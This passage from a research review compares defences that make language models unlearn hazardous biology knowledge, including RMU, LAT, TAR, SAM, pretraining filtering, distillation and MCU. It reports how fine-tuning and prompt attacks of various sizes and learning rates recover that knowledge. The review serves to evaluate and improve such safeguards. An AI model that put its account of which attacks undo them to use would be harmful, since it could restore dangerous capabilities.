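RMU+LAT did worse than plain RMU both before and after the attacks. Its lower unlearning score came entirely from weaker forgetting, since its general ability was slightly better. The best tampering attack added 31 points to RMU and 32 to RMU+LAT, and the best prompt attack added 8 and 7, respectively. As in 2024, LAT hardly changed the number of points regained, and the model that started lower also finished lower, which was the LAT model in 2024 and plain RMU in 2025.

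RMU+LAT protects no better against prompts than against fine-tuning here, which is slightly surprising. The patterns that Che and colleagues found across their attacks suggest that training against perturbed activations should protect better against prompts.

TAR was the only method that resisted the attacks, with a WMDP score of 0.36, but the model could barely write a usable answer, scoring 0.12 on MT-Bench. Che and colleagues call its robustness unremarkable for that reason. Damage to the model doesn't fully explain that robustness, though, because GradDiff's MT-Bench score was almost as low and its WMDP score still rose to 0.67 under attack.

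Che and colleagues say their fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their table of settings shows that four of the nine attacks used 400 examples and ran for 25 or 50 steps. The strongest results may have taken more training than the stated limit. The conclusion that unlearning is fragile doesn't depend on these longer attacks, because a single step on 64 examples raised the WMDP score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those examples were biology papers from the retain set, without the hazardous material.

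The best tampering attack raised the original model's score by only one point, from 0.70 to 0.71, which suggests that these larger attacks taught little new biology. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a model that already has much of this knowledge may gain less from new papers. Still, gains of 30 points or more in the unlearned models look much more like recovered knowledge than new learning.

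### Why the two tests disagree

Che and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the base model instead of Zephyr-7B, and set *c* to 20 and α to 90, where the 2024 team had used 6.5 and 1,200. They list identical settings for RMU and RMU+LAT but do not list the adversary's limit ε, which in 2024 could prevent unlearning if it was too large. RMU+LAT's higher score before any attack, 0.32 against RMU's 0.26, could reflect a milder version of that problem. It could equally be a quirk of the chosen checkpoint, since the unlearning score does not measure how a model performs under attack.

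The attacks were also much stronger in 2025. They used 64 to 400 different examples instead of two, and the best result was chosen from a larger set of attacks. A defence that only delays relearning could help against a short attack but not a longer one. That might explain why an advantage disappeared, but not why RMU+LAT finished seven points behind, which is mostly because it started six points behind.

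Chance could explain the rest, and perhaps all of it. The standard errors from 2024 imply that biology scores after relearning varied between models with a standard deviation of about 10 points for RMU and 13 for RMU-LAT. Che and colleagues compared one training run of each method. If their runs varied as much, a seven-point difference in either direction would not be unusual. The retest therefore can't show that LAT makes unlearning less durable, but it does show that adding LAT to RMU doesn't reliably help on a new model, even with three of the original authors involved.

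Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, also tested a LAT model, but their result adds little. Their measure of tamper resistance combines low WMDP biology scores with retained general ability over 500 steps of fine-tuning. A Llama 3 8B model with LAT scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. Changing the batch size of the attack moved the undefended model's score by 0.022, more than four times the difference between the two models. They don't say which LAT model they used. It may have been one that Sheshadri and colleagues trained to refuse harmful requests, which would mean it had never unlearned any biology.

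A better comparison would use models with similar WMDP scores before the attack. Che and colleagues released all eight checkpoints for each method, so anyone could look for an RMU checkpoint that, like RMU+LAT, scores about 0.32, run the same attacks on both, and see which regains more. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the difference is larger than the noise.

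## How later defences against relearning compare

Targeted LAT trains a model to withstand changes to its activations, but relearning changes its weights. Later defences mostly try to address this mismatch, either by training the model to withstand weight changes or by producing a model that never held the knowledge.

### Disturbing activations or weights

Yuan, Jin and colleagues keep the activation adversary in *Towards Robust Knowledge Unlearning* (AAAI 2025). Their method is nearly the same as GA-LAT, and they also apply it to NPO. They report that the adversary improved unlearning by more than 53.5% and reduced knowledge of neighbouring topics by less than 11.6%. To test unlearned models, they designed an attack that appends optimized strings of tokens to a question. It recovered knowledge in 55.2% of questions when the model was without this protection. Because the attack works through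 the prompt, their result supports the Harry Potter findings more than the claim about relearning.

Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, moved the adversary from the activations to the weights. They used sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique that other researchers had developed to help models generalize to new data. With ℓ<sub>f</sub> for the forget loss, ℓ<sub>r</sub> for the retain loss and λ for the balance between them, the objective is

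$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\; \ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

Here δ is a change to the weights θ, with a length of at most ρ. SAM needs no inner loop to find the worst δ. To a first approximation, it is a step of length ρ in the direction that raises the forget loss fastest, so the forget loss under attack is roughly

$$\ell_f(\theta)+\rho\,\|\nabla\ell_f(\theta)\|_2$$

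The second term penalizes any steep slope leading back to the forgotten text, so an attacker gains less from the first few steps. But the protection covers only weights within about ρ of the starting point, and ρ has to be small. A value of 0.01 worked, 0.001 helped little, and 0.1 interfered with the unlearning, much as a large ε did in LAT.

Fan and colleagues tested SAM with NPO on Zephyr-7B, the model used in the 2024 LAT experiment. Accuracy on WMDP biology was 26% after unlearning, with or without SAM. One pass over 20 forget-set examples raised it to 43% for plain NPO and 30% with SAM. One pass over 60 examples raised it to 63% and 55%, reducing SAM's advantage from 13 points to 8. The advantage was larger, at 22 points, when the attacker made three passes over the same 20 examples, which raised accuracy to 63% without SAM and 41% with it. Adding SAM lowered MMLU only from 0.44 to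 0.42, but NPO had already reduced it far more than RMU, which left it at 0.57.

### Simulating the whole attack

SAM's adversary takes one small step, but a real attacker takes many. TAR, which Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published in 2024, simulates a longer attack. During training, it copies the model, fine-tunes the copy on hazardous text and measures how much of the knowledge has returned. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would achieve less. Writing *a*(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack *a*, the objective is

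$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{tamper}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is low when the attacked copy still performs badly on the hazardous material. Computing its exact gradient would require backpropagating through every step of the simulated attack, so TAR approximates it by applying the attacked copy's gradient directly to the original weights.

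Of the methods that modify an existing model, TAR comes closest to training against the actual threat, but it takes a lot of compute because updates to the model require simulated fine-tuning runs. The resulting model may also be barely usable, as the 2025 retest found. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The released TAR model scored about 0.18, compared with about 0.45 for the same model without TAR. Eight percentage points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers.

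*TamperBench* also covers a released LAT model, but it tests refusal of harmful requests, so it bears on unlearning only indirectly. Hossain and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, trying 40 settings for each combination of attack and model. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1 and counted only attacks that lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most 10%. Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. Among the defended models, only those using TAR, which lowered the worst score by 0.12, and a method called CRL showed even a partial improvement, so LAT gave no clear protection.

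The same benchmark shows that a defence's effectiveness can depend heavily on the size of the attack. Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster against an attacker limited to 64 steps and 2% harmful data, and it reduced one model's harmfulness score under that attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR in that experiment had a harmfulness score of at least 0.82.

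### Models that never held the knowledge

A developer can avoid unlearning by removing hazardous text before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the pretraining documents. A weaker version used a classifier to restore some harmless documents in the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute, and the team saw no loss of ability outside biology. The main drawback is that filtering can't repair a model that has already been trained.

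O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on hazardous biology text for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this better than any other defence in the study, and fine-tuning on WikiText did not raise their biology scores. Even 10,000 steps is a modest attack in absolute terms, since each run took about 17 hours on two GPUs. The filtered models could also use hazardous information placed in the prompt, and no defence withstood that attack combined with fine-tuning.

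*Deep Ignorance* also contains the most direct later evidence on LAT. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking (called RR in the 2025 retest) to an unfiltered model. Circuit breaking trains a model to make its activations on forget-set text orthogonal (at right angles) to the original ones. The team trained one version with circuit breaking alone and another that added latent adversaries at six layers. The two performed about equally overall, although the LAT version tended to resist some prompt attacks better. Ordinary fine-tuning on WikiText quickly undid both.

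Adding LAT to a different method, on a different model, again produced no clear gain against fine-tuning. The small benefit against prompts is also consistent with Che and colleagues' analysis of attack patterns. Stephen Casper co-led this study too, and the team now credits the 2024 work with only "modest improvements" in tamper resistance.

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to achieve the same end with less compute. Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another model's outputs. In their first experiment, they trained a small model on English and Korean and a second on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one. Its outputs almost perfectly matched the English-only model's, yet it relearned Korean much faster than that model did. A student that started from random weights and imitated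 the same outputs relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

The bilingual model's weights evidently still held something that no longer showed in its outputs. This is a problem for any method that starts from the old weights, including LAT, although LAT at least checks the model's outputs both normally and with perturbed activations.

Lee and colleagues therefore unlearn first and distil the result into a new model. To save compute, their method UNDO can start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model in place of a completely random one:

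$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

*N* is random noise and β sets its scale. Raising α from 0 towards 1 erases more of the old weights, so relearning is slower and distillation takes more compute. They attacked the students with up to 500 steps of fine-tuning at several learning rates (the size of each update) and reported the attacker's best result. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute.

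That comparison comes from small models trained on languages and arithmetic. On WMDP, with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2-2B, distillation slowed relearning but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. The team suspects that it distilled for too short a time, using only 0.015% as much text as the original training data.

### The size of the attacks

The studies tested these defences against attacks of very different sizes. The table gives the largest number of distinct examples and the largest number of training steps used in each study's tests on hazardous biology. These two figures may come from different runs.

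| Study | Defence tested | Examples | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues | LAT | 2 | 20 |
| Fan and colleagues | SAM | 60 | 15 |
| Che and colleagues | Eight unlearning methods | 400 | 50 |
| Łucki and colleagues | Existing unlearning methods | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues | TAR | 54,258 | 500 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Data filtering | 80,000 | 10,000 |

Most of these figures come from a survey in *Deep Ignorance*. The survey understates the attacks by Fan and colleagues and by Che and colleagues, so the table uses the larger figures from those two papers.

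The 2024 LAT test used by far the least data. With two examples per step, the model processed 40 passages during the attack, compared with 160,000 in *Deep Ignorance*. Surviving such a small attack would have been weak evidence of durability, and the LAT models did not survive it. A larger attack is not always more informative, because the survey records how long each study trained, but many models failed long before the end.

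### A common yardstick

In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on ten earlier defences. They counted how many fine-tuning steps each model needed to score above 60% on WMDP biology, up to a limit of 510, at several learning rates. The figures below are averages over three runs.

| Model | Starting score | Steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ | Steps at 10⁻⁵ | Steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
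|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no unlearning | 0.482 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Circuit breaking (RR) | 0.251 | 33 | 23 | 23 |
| RMU | 0.259 | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 0.282 | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO with SAM | 0.275 | 73 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | 0.290 | 126 | 66 | 66 |
| Filtered model | 0.408 | – | Not reached | 126 |

Even Llama with no unlearning needed 30 steps at the lowest rate shown. Che and colleagues measured 0.70 for a similar model without any fine-tuning, so some of those steps probably adapted the model to the test. By this measure, RMU added only about ten steps to the attack.

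SAM's advantage over plain NPO is also small. At 5 × 10⁻⁶ it added seven steps, and each method had a standard deviation of 11. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* likewise reports that SAM's benefits varied between settings and often came with a loss of general ability.

TAR lasted about three times as long as RMU, but its apparent strength depended on the attack's learning rate. At 10⁻⁶, it scored only 0.307 after 510 steps, and an evaluator who tested only that rate would have thought it nearly immune, but at 10⁻⁵ it lasted 66 steps. Because an attacker can choose the rate, the fastest successful attack matters most.

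The table does not include RMU-LAT, so its place has to be inferred. LAT hardly changed how much RMU regained in the 2025 retest, and it made little overall difference to circuit breaking. At the lowest rate shown, RMU needed 40 steps and circuit breaking needed 33. With LAT, either would probably still need a few dozen steps, far fewer than TAR.

Rosati and colleagues also prove that a capable attacker can undo a broad class of defences that only slow fine-tuning, with effort that grows linearly with model size.

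### What the filtered model's resistance means

The filtered model did best in the table, but 126 steps is far fewer than 10,000. Part of the difference may come from the questions. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP biology, so they removed questions that other models could guess from the answer options alone. A model can therefore pass 60% on the ordinary benchmark with less knowledge than the score suggests. The filtered model also has a different base from the Llama models, and the table does not include its unfiltered counterpart.

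Some of the same researchers later made that comparison. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance* for 293 steps, three times each. They then repeated the test after rewriting each model's weights in a form that leaves its outputs unchanged. The table shows accuracy on the fine-tuning questions and on held-out questions, and the median number of steps to reach 60% on the fine-tuning questions.

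| Model | Training accuracy | Held-out accuracy | Steps to 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

Rewriting the weights made the filtered model learn the training questions as quickly as the unfiltered one. It also made the unfiltered model slower to learn them than the filtered one, although nobody had removed any knowledge from it. So slow relearning is poor evidence that a model has lost the knowledge.

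Rosati and colleagues go further and call the resistance in *Deep Ignorance* an artifact of how the weights were expressed, but their results don't fully support this. Held-out accuracy is the better measure of recovered knowledge, because a model can memorize its training questions. On that measure, the rewritten filtered model still finished six points behind the ordinary unfiltered one. With three runs each, the gap is about 1.9 standard errors, so it is unclear whether the filter kept some of its advantage. The test was also much shorter than the 10,000-step attack and used plain gradient descent, and the effect of rewriting the weights may differ with other optimizers.

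More generally, the paper proves that limiting the information a model retains cannot by itself guarantee slow relearning, because learning speed also depends on how the outputs respond to changes in the weights. In one constructed example, a model retains no information about the hazardous task and still learns it in a single step. This makes it harder to rely on relearning tests to confirm complete removal.

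### Choosing which activations to change

The most promising recent results come from changing which directions in the activations unlearning affects. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* reports that ordinary unlearning mainly alters the few dominant directions, along which activations vary most, and that relearning often reverses more than 90% of those changes. Changes along minor directions last longer. The paper's method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that training has to act on the minor ones.

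The test fine-tunes the unlearned model on 80% of the forget set and measures accuracy on the remaining 20%, so the attack does not simply teach the answers. The table shows results on WMDP biology for Llama-3.1-8B, which scored 64.0% before unlearning. The base method, MLP Breaking, disrupts the outputs of the model's MLP layers, which are thought to store much of its factual knowledge. CIR, an earlier technique by Filip Sondej and Yushi Yang, removes dominant directions from the weight updates.

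| Method | Unlearned | Relearned | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| With MCU | 29.1% | 57.5% | 60.3% |
| With CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| With CIR and MCU | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

With CIR and MCU combined, the model regained only 3.6 points and kept almost all of its original MMLU score of 65.1%. Most of the resistance to relearning came from CIR, since MCU alone barely helped. MCU made a larger difference on WMDP cyber, where adding it to CIR lowered the score after relearning from 37.2% to 31.6%. Neither technique was among the ten defences in the common test, and TAR's near-immunity at a single learning rate shows that such results can depend heavily on the attacker's settings.
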